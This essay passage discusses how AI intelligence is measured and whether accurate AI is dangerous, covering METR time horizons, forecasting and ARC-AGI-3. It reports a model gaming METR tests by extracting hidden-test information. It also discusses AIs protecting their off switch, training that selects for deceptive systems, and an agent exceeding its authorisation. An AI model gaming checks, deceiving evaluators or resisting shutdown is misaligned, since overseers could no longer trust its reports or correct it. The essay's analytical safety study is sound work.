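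The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and the questions cover events only about four months ahead. A bot's rank also depends heavily on which entrants are counted. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a simpler bot that came 33rd in the spring cup. That put it in the top 3% of 1,130 people, but it was also 33rd among the 54 who had answered most of the questions, which is below the middle.

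Agents produced these results, not language models answering from memory. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen writes that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic. He still thinks AI judgment is generally worse than human judgment, but he now thinks judgment matters less in forecasting than he used to believe, because people often use it in place of analysis they don't have time to do.

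Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a possible limit to this success. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. An agent needs this kind of forecast to choose between actions. Experts at the institute think the AIs are improving but still trail the best humans. The institute's researchers are now testing causal forecasts in a strategy game, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

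Both human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set in mathematics, by the end of the year. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge have since proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. One such surprise is compatible with good calibration, since 5% of events given a 5% chance should happen. Errors in the same direction year after year are better evidence of poor calibration, although they may share a cause.

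It is also unclear how much better forecasts could get. If the remaining errors come mostly from events that nobody could foresee, AIs will level off near the best human scores. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* considers this possible but gives AIs about a 70% chance of going well beyond humans. If scores level off, forecasting tournaments will no longer show which of two excellent predictors is better.

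### How long a task can an agent finish?

Since nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's measure, researchers use collections of tasks instead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. It then fits a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

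A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent whose horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

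To locate a horizon, METR needs tasks that are too hard for the agent, and by 2026 it was running out of them. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes measurements that METR published on 20 November, using a new suite that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises press reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI systems can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

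METR also added tasks that require judgment, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but this is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm.

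Critics doubt that even the older measurements show much about general ability. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is a low standard and that the tasks cover only software. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. METR partly agrees. It says its tasks are tidier than most paid work and that its times reflect people new to a project, who are slower than those who know it well.

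Figures from inside AI companies better reflect ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

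Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from such data that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's older results gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. Much of this difference could be due to expertise, since people who know a project may work up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, but the extrapolated lengths would still be three or four times as long. The exact figures are uncertain because Naam had to adjust OpenAI's data for impossible tasks and broken tools.

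Cheating can also inflate an agent's score. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests, and on another it found source code containing the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

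An agent that cheats on a programming test succeeds if the goal is a high score but fails if the goal is working software. Cheating also takes an accurate understanding of how the test works. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing between these goals by defining the goal as whatever earns reward, but an examiner who wants to know what the agent can do has to choose one.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's puzzles, puts a system in small game-like worlds without instructions. The system has to find out what its actions do and how to win, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. Stockfish couldn't attempt the test because it accepts only chess positions as input.

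The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view as it plays. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other companies' models. It also said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

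The model was the same in both tests, so which score measures Astra's intelligence depends on whether we count the harness as part of the agent. If the harness is part of the agent, as working memory is part of a person, Astra plays these games almost perfectly. If the harness is equipment, like the money in the example of the man with ten billion dollars, the lower score is a better measure of the model.

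Chollet's definition also takes prior experience into account. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while large language models train on trillions, at least 10,000 times as many. Language models learn very inefficiently if that training counts as experience. But if it is more like evolution, which gave the child a brain ready to learn language, then only learning after training counts, and a system that masters a new game in a few dozen moves learns fast. Chollet's formula requires a figure for prior knowledge, but nobody knows how to measure what evolution built into a child in the same units as training text.

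### Achievement or intelligence

In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) think that people often mistake achievement for intelligence in AI. They define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal using perceptual and cognitive processes, and define artificial intelligence the same way, except that the system uses computational algorithms. They count doing well at tasks one has trained for as achievement or, at a high level, expertise. They object to Legg and Hutter's definition partly because it doesn't require the goals to be novel.

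On this view, Stockfish is an expert at chess, and a language model that passes a law exam after reading thousands of similar questions has shown achievement. Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that there was much more evidence of achievement and expertise in AI than of intelligence.

Whether that still holds depends on what "novel" means. The Riemann hypothesis had no known proof to copy, and nobody knew the answers to the forecasting questions. But the models had trained extensively on mathematics and forecasting. Gignac and Szodorai say that, ideally, test-takers would not know even the type of question, and neither case comes close to that. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer because each world has its own rules, although developers know what kind of test it is and can train models for it.

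Few human tests would meet this standard of novelty either. Gignac and Szodorai illustrate good scoring with a question about the meaning of "ambiguous", which only someone who has already learned the word can answer. Novelty is better treated as a matter of degree, and by that measure the AI systems of 2026 show considerably more intelligence than those of 2024.

Two other parts of their definition conflict when applied to Astra. "Maximal capacity" supports using the score of 99.9%, since that is the best the system did. But they also want standardised tests, with the same procedure for everyone, which supports using 62.7%. Examiners can usually meet both requirements with people, because everyone can sit the same test and try their hardest, but AI models may each need different software to do their best.

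They also require scoring by objective criteria that experts widely agree on. METR's judgment tasks probably don't meet this requirement, since experts can disagree about whether a test is useful or a philosophical argument is good. Applying the definition strictly would therefore exclude the work that models do worst at, and make them look more intelligent.

### Which disagreements are about the word

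Each system does well by some criteria and badly by others:

| Criterion | Stockfish | Language model without tools | Agent doing long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate belief | Excellent about chess, nothing else | Very broad, but often states guesses as facts | Broad, and can check; close to the best humans at short-range forecasting |
| Success across environments | One environment | Many kinds of question, but cannot act on the world | Many kinds of computer work, with uneven reliability |
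| Efficiency of learning | Learns nothing from playing | Can learn within a conversation, after enormous training | Learns new games well, and how well depends on the harness |
| Prediction and steering | Superb at both within chess | Predicts widely, steers only the conversation | Does both in many domains, less well where judgment matters |

People who call the chess engine Stockfish intelligent and people who call it a mere calculator expect it to play the same moves, so they disagree only about the word "intelligent". Much of the argument over whether language models "really" believe things is similarly about the word "believe". Whether an internal state affects a model's answers is a factual question, but what more that state needs to count as a belief depends on how the word is defined.

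Chen's condition that the system must benefit from its predictions raises another verbal question. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million by betting with the help of AI, although his firm's bots did not finish in the top five of the summer cup. The developer got the money, and his AI has no use for it. Whether the AI can benefit depends on whether we count gains it makes for someone else.

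Other disagreements are about facts that researchers can discover, such as how often agents succeed at ordinary work, whether AIs can forecast the effects of a policy, and how much a harness adds to a score. If Naam is right about the gap between tests and work, then however a company defines intelligence, it will expect too much of AI agents if it plans its staffing around METR's chart.

Chen wants "intelligent" to mean the same in "this AI agent is more intelligent than that one" as in "she is more intelligent than he". But people use the word to predict what else someone can do. Human abilities tend to go together, so an employer who learns that an applicant is among the world's best forecasters can reasonably expect her to judge an argument well or design a useful test. Gignac and Szodorai similarly propose defining AGI by what an AI system's performances on different tasks have in common.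 Current agents can match professional forecasters and still fail to design a single test that METR's staff would use, so the word "intelligent" is a worse guide to what else an agent can do than to what else a person can do.

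## Whether an accurate AI is a dangerous one

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base their argument about the danger of AI on a difference between beliefs and goals. According to the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, two minds with the same starting information will tend to make the same predictions as they get better at predicting, because there is only one world for their predictions to match, but nothing similar makes their goals converge.

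Suppose two Weather Watchers arrive on a planet where it rains on either 60% or 40% of days. One starts with a credence of 0.9 that the figure is 60%, and the other starts with 0.1. If 60 of the first 100 days are wet, Bayes' rule raises both credences above 0.99. But if one Watcher loves rain and the other hates it, those 100 days give neither any reason to change that preference.

The companion argues that if engineers train an AI to predict the next picture from a webcam pointed at the sky, any method that works well will assign high probability to blue, grey or black and almost none to plaid. More data and computing power may remove a mistake the AI keeps making, but they do not bring an AI's goals closer to the ones its engineers wanted. The logarithmic score measures how well an AI predicts, but engineers have no simple score for its goals that an AI couldn't game.

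Beliefs converge less completely than this suggests, because evidence doesn't settle every question. The two networks that Liu and colleagues trained both predicted orbits well, but one relied mainly on ellipses and the other on forces, so their predictions might differ greatly if another star passed by. This weakens the claim that beliefs converge, but it gives no reason to expect that goals will. The argument leaves open how often developers will succeed in giving an AI the goals they want. It shows only that making the AI more accurate won't give it those goals.

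### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the best-known statement of the idea that an agent's intelligence does not determine its goals. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, a highly intelligent AI might care only about the number of paperclips in the universe.

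Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, which he describes as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This makes the thesis easier to defend, because it would be surprising if becoming more skilled at pursuing one's goals, whatever they are, required a particular goal. The thesis is more controversial if intelligence is accurate belief about everything, including right and wrong, because some philosophers think that certain beliefs change what people want.

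The thesis is also only about what is possible. It does not imply that a dangerous goal is likely, or that engineers could easily give an AI any goal they chose. Bostrom separately suggests that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human values.

A second thesis in the same paper, *instrumental convergence*, connects accuracy with danger more directly. It holds that agents with very different final goals will have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. A paperclip-maker and a poetry-writer can both usually achieve more if nobody switches them off or changes what they want. Bostrom thinks that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise such reasons. An AI can plan to protect its off switch only if its picture of its situation is accurate enough to include the switch.

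These reasons depend on the goal and the situation. An AI whose only goal is to finish a calculation in the next minute gains little from surviving until next year. An AI with no goals has no reason to protect itself, however much knowledge it has.

### Would an accurate mind discover morality?

Some people are more hopeful about accurate AI. They argue that if there are truths about right and wrong, a mind with accurate beliefs about everything would know them, and so would see that human lives matter more than paperclips and act accordingly. In 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expressed a related worry that anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis as a practical claim can no longer regard education and knowledge as ways of making people morally better.

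Besides the AI's general accuracy, the hopeful argument requires that there be moral truths to know and that knowing them would motivate the AI strongly enough to override whatever else it wants.

Philosophers disagree about the first premise. If moral statements only express attitudes, or are all false, an AI could know every fact without learning that it should spare us.

Even if there are moral truths, an AI might not find them. Defenders of the argument say that people discover moral truths by reasoning, as they do mathematical ones, so an AI that could work out calculus should be able to work out that suffering is bad. But mistakes in mathematics tend to lead to failed predictions, such as when a bridge collapses under a load it was calculated to carry. It is hard to think of an observation that would differ if suffering were not bad. An AI trained to predict would need to know what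 people believe about morality, since this affects what they do, but it could predict their behavior perfectly without deciding whether their beliefs are right.

The second premise conflicts with David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom finds support in this view but doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an AI might have other desires strong enough to outweigh them. It might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs, or work in such an alien way that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

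Both sides use an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he suffers like anyone else. Parfit thought this indifference irrational. Someone who agrees may expect a good enough reasoner to abandon it, and to stop caring only about paperclips too.

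Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational. He points out that the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning, which are the abilities that matter for working out what a powerful system would do. The example is also awkward for anyone who expects accurate beliefs to correct bad goals. In Parfit's description, the man has no false beliefs about pain, the calendar or who will be suffering. If he lacks a true belief, it must be that he has reason to care about Tuesdays, and the dispute is over whether anyone can know that.

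The hopeful argument could still be right. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.8 to there being moral truths, 0.8 to a very intelligent AI finding them if they exist, and 0.8 to the AI acting on them if it does. The probability of all three is then about 0.51. That is a reason to be less sure of disaster, but it leaves a probability of about 0.49 that at least one condition fails, which is too great a risk to accept. Even if the AI found the true morality and acted on it, we might not enjoy living under it.

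### Intelligence or optimisation?

The word "intelligence" suggests wisdom and learning, which may be why the hopeful argument appeals to people. Some writers on AI risk therefore prefer to speak of "optimisation processes", which push the world towards some result. That phrase doesn't suggest wisdom, so few people would expect a powerful optimisation process to be kind.

On an internet forum, a critic objected that people using the new phrase were assuming what they needed to prove. A program that designs aeroplane wings may test an enormous number of shapes in a simulator without affecting any real wings or air. To optimise something outside the computer, a system would need a model of the outside world and a goal that refers to it, and the critic thought such goals were extremely hard to define. In the critic's view, people who described intelligence as a process that changes its environment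 to reach a predetermined result had picked out the frightening cases and left out almost everything normally called intelligent.

The critic gave two examples in which a system's intelligence doesn't match the size of its effects on the world. A thermostat with a powerful heater controls a room's temperature strongly but is not intelligent. If two agents both want to achieve something while disturbing the world as little as possible, the more intelligent one may change the world less because it finds a neater solution.

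The other participant preferred "optimiser" because it covers things that aren't frightening, artificial or clearly intelligent. The two never agreed on what they were arguing about, and the conversation ended in irritation.

The critic was right that the choice of word can hide a premise. If intelligence means success at achieving goals in many environments, it is almost true by definition that a more intelligent AI with harmful goals could do more harm. If intelligence means accurate belief, the claim also needs the premise that the AI will act on its beliefs. Chen's definition requires a system to benefit from its predictions, which excludes a perfectly accurate forecaster with no goals. Nobody using that definition could therefore call such a forecaster both fully intelligent and safe.

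But the missing premise is much easier to supply now than when most AI programs worked inside simulators. Companies deliberately give language models control of tools, along with tasks to complete in the outside world. The resulting system has a model of the world and acts on it, whether people call the system an intelligence or an optimiser.

### An AI that only forms beliefs

If the danger comes from combining knowledge with goals, one solution is to build systems that have knowledge but no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called *Scientist AI*.

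They think dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals, and *affordances* (available ways of acting on the world). A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but can't move, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, remove the goals, and restrict the affordances to reporting probabilities. It would be rather like a Weather Watcher that answers questions.

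The system has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories that could explain the data and assigns each a probability. An *inference machine* uses those theories to answer questions. Suppose the world model gives a probability of 0.6 to a theory on which a new drug has a 90% chance of working, and 0.4 to a theory on which the chance is 20%. The inference machine should put the drug's chance of working at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. A system that used only the more probable theory would put it at 0.9 and be overconfident.

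Unlike an ordinary language model, Scientist AI would also distinguish between what people write and what is true. If its data include the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", it should infer that somebody wrote the sentence and treat its truth as a separate question that the data leave unobserved. A model that imitates text does not need this distinction, as with the pamphlet about the moon landings.

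Bengio and colleagues expect the design to be safe because each question has only one correct probability, given the data and the starting assumptions. A system that always reports that probability cannot choose an answer for its effects. A real network would only approximate it, but they expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, which would make the system both more accurate and safer. They think that more computing power makes agents less safe.

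One proposed use of an accurate AI is as a *guardrail* that checks other AI systems' planned actions. The guardrail estimates the probability that an action will cause serious harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. If the harm would be 1,000 times as bad as losing the benefit of a harmless action, the guardrail should block any action whose probability of harm is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

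A guardrail like this needs to estimate the probability of rare disasters accurately, and good average accuracy doesn't guarantee that. If the true probability of a disaster is 1% and the system estimates 0.01%, the error adds only about 0.0001 to its expected Brier penalty, but the guardrail lets through an action it should have blocked. The logarithmic score would penalise the error more heavily because it gives more weight to thresholds near zero.

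### Forecasts that change the world

The argument that there is only one right answer assumes that the answer doesn't affect what happens. Suppose a famous AI forecasts the chance that a bank will fail. If it announces 10%, depositors stay calm and the chance of failure is 10%. If it announces 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 99%. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the AI should make.

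The alarming forecast would score better because it makes the result more certain. Its expected Brier penalty is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, compared with 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the calm forecast. An AI trained on the results of its own public forecasts could learn to ruin banks even if accuracy were the only goal it was given.

Bengio and colleagues plan to avoid this by making the training objective independent of the system's effects on the real world. They also suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence. This removes the incentive but makes the predictions somewhat less accurate about the actual world. If people read the forecast and react to it, a prediction that ignores their reaction may turn out wrong.

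### Does good prediction need planning?

The companion to *If Anyone Builds It* doubts that anyone could build a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts. The physicist in its example had to plan experiments, and even someone who only thinks has to choose which thoughts to have and in what order, which the companion also counts as steering. It adds that real AI systems do not have separate parts for predicting and steering.

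Bengio and colleagues answer the point about experiments by leaving people to carry them out, so the AI doesn't have to want the answers. Their system would supply probabilities that a scientist could use to work out which experiment would be most informative. Suppose two theories are equally likely. In one experiment, the first theory gives a 90% chance of a positive result and the second gives 10%. In another, the figures are 60% and 40%. The first experiment provides 0.53 bits of information on average about which theory is right, and the second only 0.03, so the scientist can choose the first.

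This seems a good reply for a single experiment, but a research programme lasting years would need many such choices, including some about equipment and money. People would have to make them all or hand some to an agent. Scientist AI might then be slower than a rival that did everything itself, which would give companies a reason to prefer the rival.

The point about choosing thoughts is harder to answer. Bengio and colleagues describe both reasoning and planning as searches for a good solution among a vast number of possibilities. A system that searches for theories is doing something like steering, but among ideas rather than in the outside world. Stockfish also searches, and nobody fears that it will pursue goals outside chess. The companion needs to show that this sort of search, when powerful enough, tends to produce goals about the outside world, and Bengio and colleagues need to show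 that their training would prevent this. Neither side has been able to test its claim on a system as powerful as the ones they have in mind.

People could also supply the goals. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could ask the system which action would best achieve a goal, take that action, report what happened and ask again. Software could automate these steps, much as it already turns language models into agents. The safety of an accurate predictor therefore depends partly on who has access to it, and Bengio and colleagues call for technical, security and legal measures to prevent such misuse.

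### True answers and honest answers

A system with accurate beliefs is useful as an adviser only if it reports them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *truthful* answers, which are true, from *honest* answers, which state what the system itself considers most likely.

A Weather Watcher that sees a ring around the moon has a credence of 0.63 in rain. If it says "rain" and the next day is dry, its answer was honest but not truthful. Had it said "dry" despite thinking rain more likely, its answer would have been truthful but not honest. But Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, the honest answers of a sufficiently capable system are exactly the true ones.

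Training systems to be honest by rewarding true answers is difficult because the people who give the rewards don't always know what is true. Friedl and colleagues use the example of an AI that judges whether computer code is correct, with a human engineer marking its answers. The AI could learn to say either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would think.

Suppose the engineer marks 1,000 pieces of code and always overlooks one type of bug, which occurs in 10 of them. An AI that reports the truth is marked correct on 990 pieces, while one that predicts the engineer's verdict is marked correct on all 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove in general that if an evaluator makes mistakes that an AI can learn, every AI that performs as well as possible under that training will copy the evaluator, including the mistakes.

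Now suppose the engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples, because they are all easy to check. Both AIs get 1,000 marks, so the marks give no reason to prefer one to the other. Their answers will differ only later, on code too subtle for the engineer to check. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is perfect.

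The theorem does not give the probability of a dishonest result. It applies to training that treats all systems with equal performance alike, so a method might avoid it by favouring some of them for another reason, such as what researchers find when they examine a system's internal states. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. If the AI uses concepts that people lack, even defining an honest answer becomes difficult.

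Their standard of honesty is also too weak for a guardrail. Under that standard, a system that gives an action a 1% chance of causing a disaster can honestly answer "no disaster", because that is the most likely outcome. A guardrail needs the probability itself, which Scientist AI is meant to provide.

Friedl and colleagues say that their results apply to Scientist AI as well as to agents, but *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) offers a formal argument that a predictor of this type would probably be safe. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions to get a harmful plan past the guardrail. The argument depends on the assumptions that such coordinated patterns are rare among the networks from which training starts and that training does not directly encourage them.

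Errors can be much more likely to hide a danger when they are coordinated than when they are independent. Suppose 20 different questions could each expose a danger, and a network has an even chance of getting each one wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 answers hide the danger is about one in a million. But if all the answers depend on one theory, such as that a chemical is harmless, a mistake in that theory could make them all wrong. The chance that all 20 hide the danger would then be as high as the chance of that one mistake.

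The two papers are compatible. Friedl and colleagues prove that training which doesn't distinguish between equally capable systems may produce a dishonest one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* assumes that dangerous systems are rare among these and concludes that training is unlikely to produce one. Which result matters more in practice depends on whether that assumption holds for real networks. The second paper's guarantees also cover only dangers that arise inside the predictor, not those that arise when someone builds it into an agent.

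### When selection rewards deception

Training may favour dishonest systems, which is worse than failing to distinguish them from honest ones. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a future in which AI systems design their own successors and people decide how much computing power each successor gets. In this model, an AI's fitness is the share of computing power it receives.

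In one version of the model, fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and the other from deceiving the people who judge it. Harris assumes that total fitness has an upper limit, and that every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a copy of itself whose descendants are all further copies. He proves that average fitness then approaches the highest value the AIs can reach. Because fitness is a sum, this happens only if capability and deception both approach their maximum.

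Suppose capability gives an AI a fitness of 8, and a talent for deception adds 3. If honest and deceptive AIs start in equal numbers and each type only copies itself, the deceptive ones will outnumber the honest ones by 24 to 1 after ten generations, since (11/8)¹⁰ is about 24. If deception adds only 0.1, the deceptive AIs still win eventually, but they lead by only 1.13 to 1 after ten generations and need about 200 generations to reach 12 to 1, which would give people plenty of time to notice and change how they judge AIs.

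The result holds only if deception raises an AI's fitness. If evaluators catch deceivers often enough and cut off their computing power, deception lowers fitness, and selection favours honesty under the same mathematics. Harris also assumes that deceptiveness doesn't affect how well an AI designs capable successors, and he leaves out communication between AIs and changes in how people respond. The model is a warning about a possible incentive to deceive, but it doesn't predict the strength of that incentive.

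Harris suggests relying on automatic tests instead of human judgment, since an AI can't raise its test score by being charming. He admits that AIs could still get high scores without doing what the tests are meant to measure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this when it extracted information about METR's hidden tests.

This differs from what Hoffman expects of natural selection. Selection in Harris's model favours AIs that *tell people* false things, and an AI will do that better if it accurately predicts what they will believe and what they will check. The exception may be a system whose evaluators can read its internal states. If they could detect a lie but not a sincere mistake, an AI that believed its own false reports might do best, like the people in Trivers's theory who deceive themselves in order to deceive others. The evaluators' ability to detect lies would then have caused selection for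 false belief.

### Would a poor picture of the world be safer?

If accurate knowledge makes a harmful AI more effective, an AI tuned only to its payoffs might be safer because it would understand less. This is often true of narrow systems. Stockfish doesn't represent its users or its off switch, so it can't scheme against them. Bengio and colleagues list narrow knowledge, short planning horizons, and limited ways of acting among the means of making an AI less dangerous.

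The suggestion works less well for the systems that worry people most. An AI that successfully pursues many different goals needs an accurate model of how its actions affect the world, at least under the conditions of the theorem by Richens and colleagues. Payoff-tuning leaves out whatever doesn't affect the payoff, but the people who can reward, stop or retrain an agent with long-term goals affect its payoff a lot. The agent might therefore model those people very accurately even if its picture of the world is poor in general.

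Capable systems can also cause trouble that doesn't come from misunderstanding. Suppose a company tests an AI agent that does its work extremely well but sometimes goes beyond what its users have authorised. That conduct would give the company good reason not to release it.

A poor model of the world has its own dangers. The delivery robot that had to choose between the ferry and the road could earn its full reward with a model that left out the ducks by the dock. If the quickest way to the ferry runs through their nests, a robot with that model will destroy them without foreseeing it. A robot with an accurate model could at least predict the damage, so its designers could tell it to avoid any route that harms the ducks. Before they could give the first robot that instruction, they would have to teach it what ducks are.
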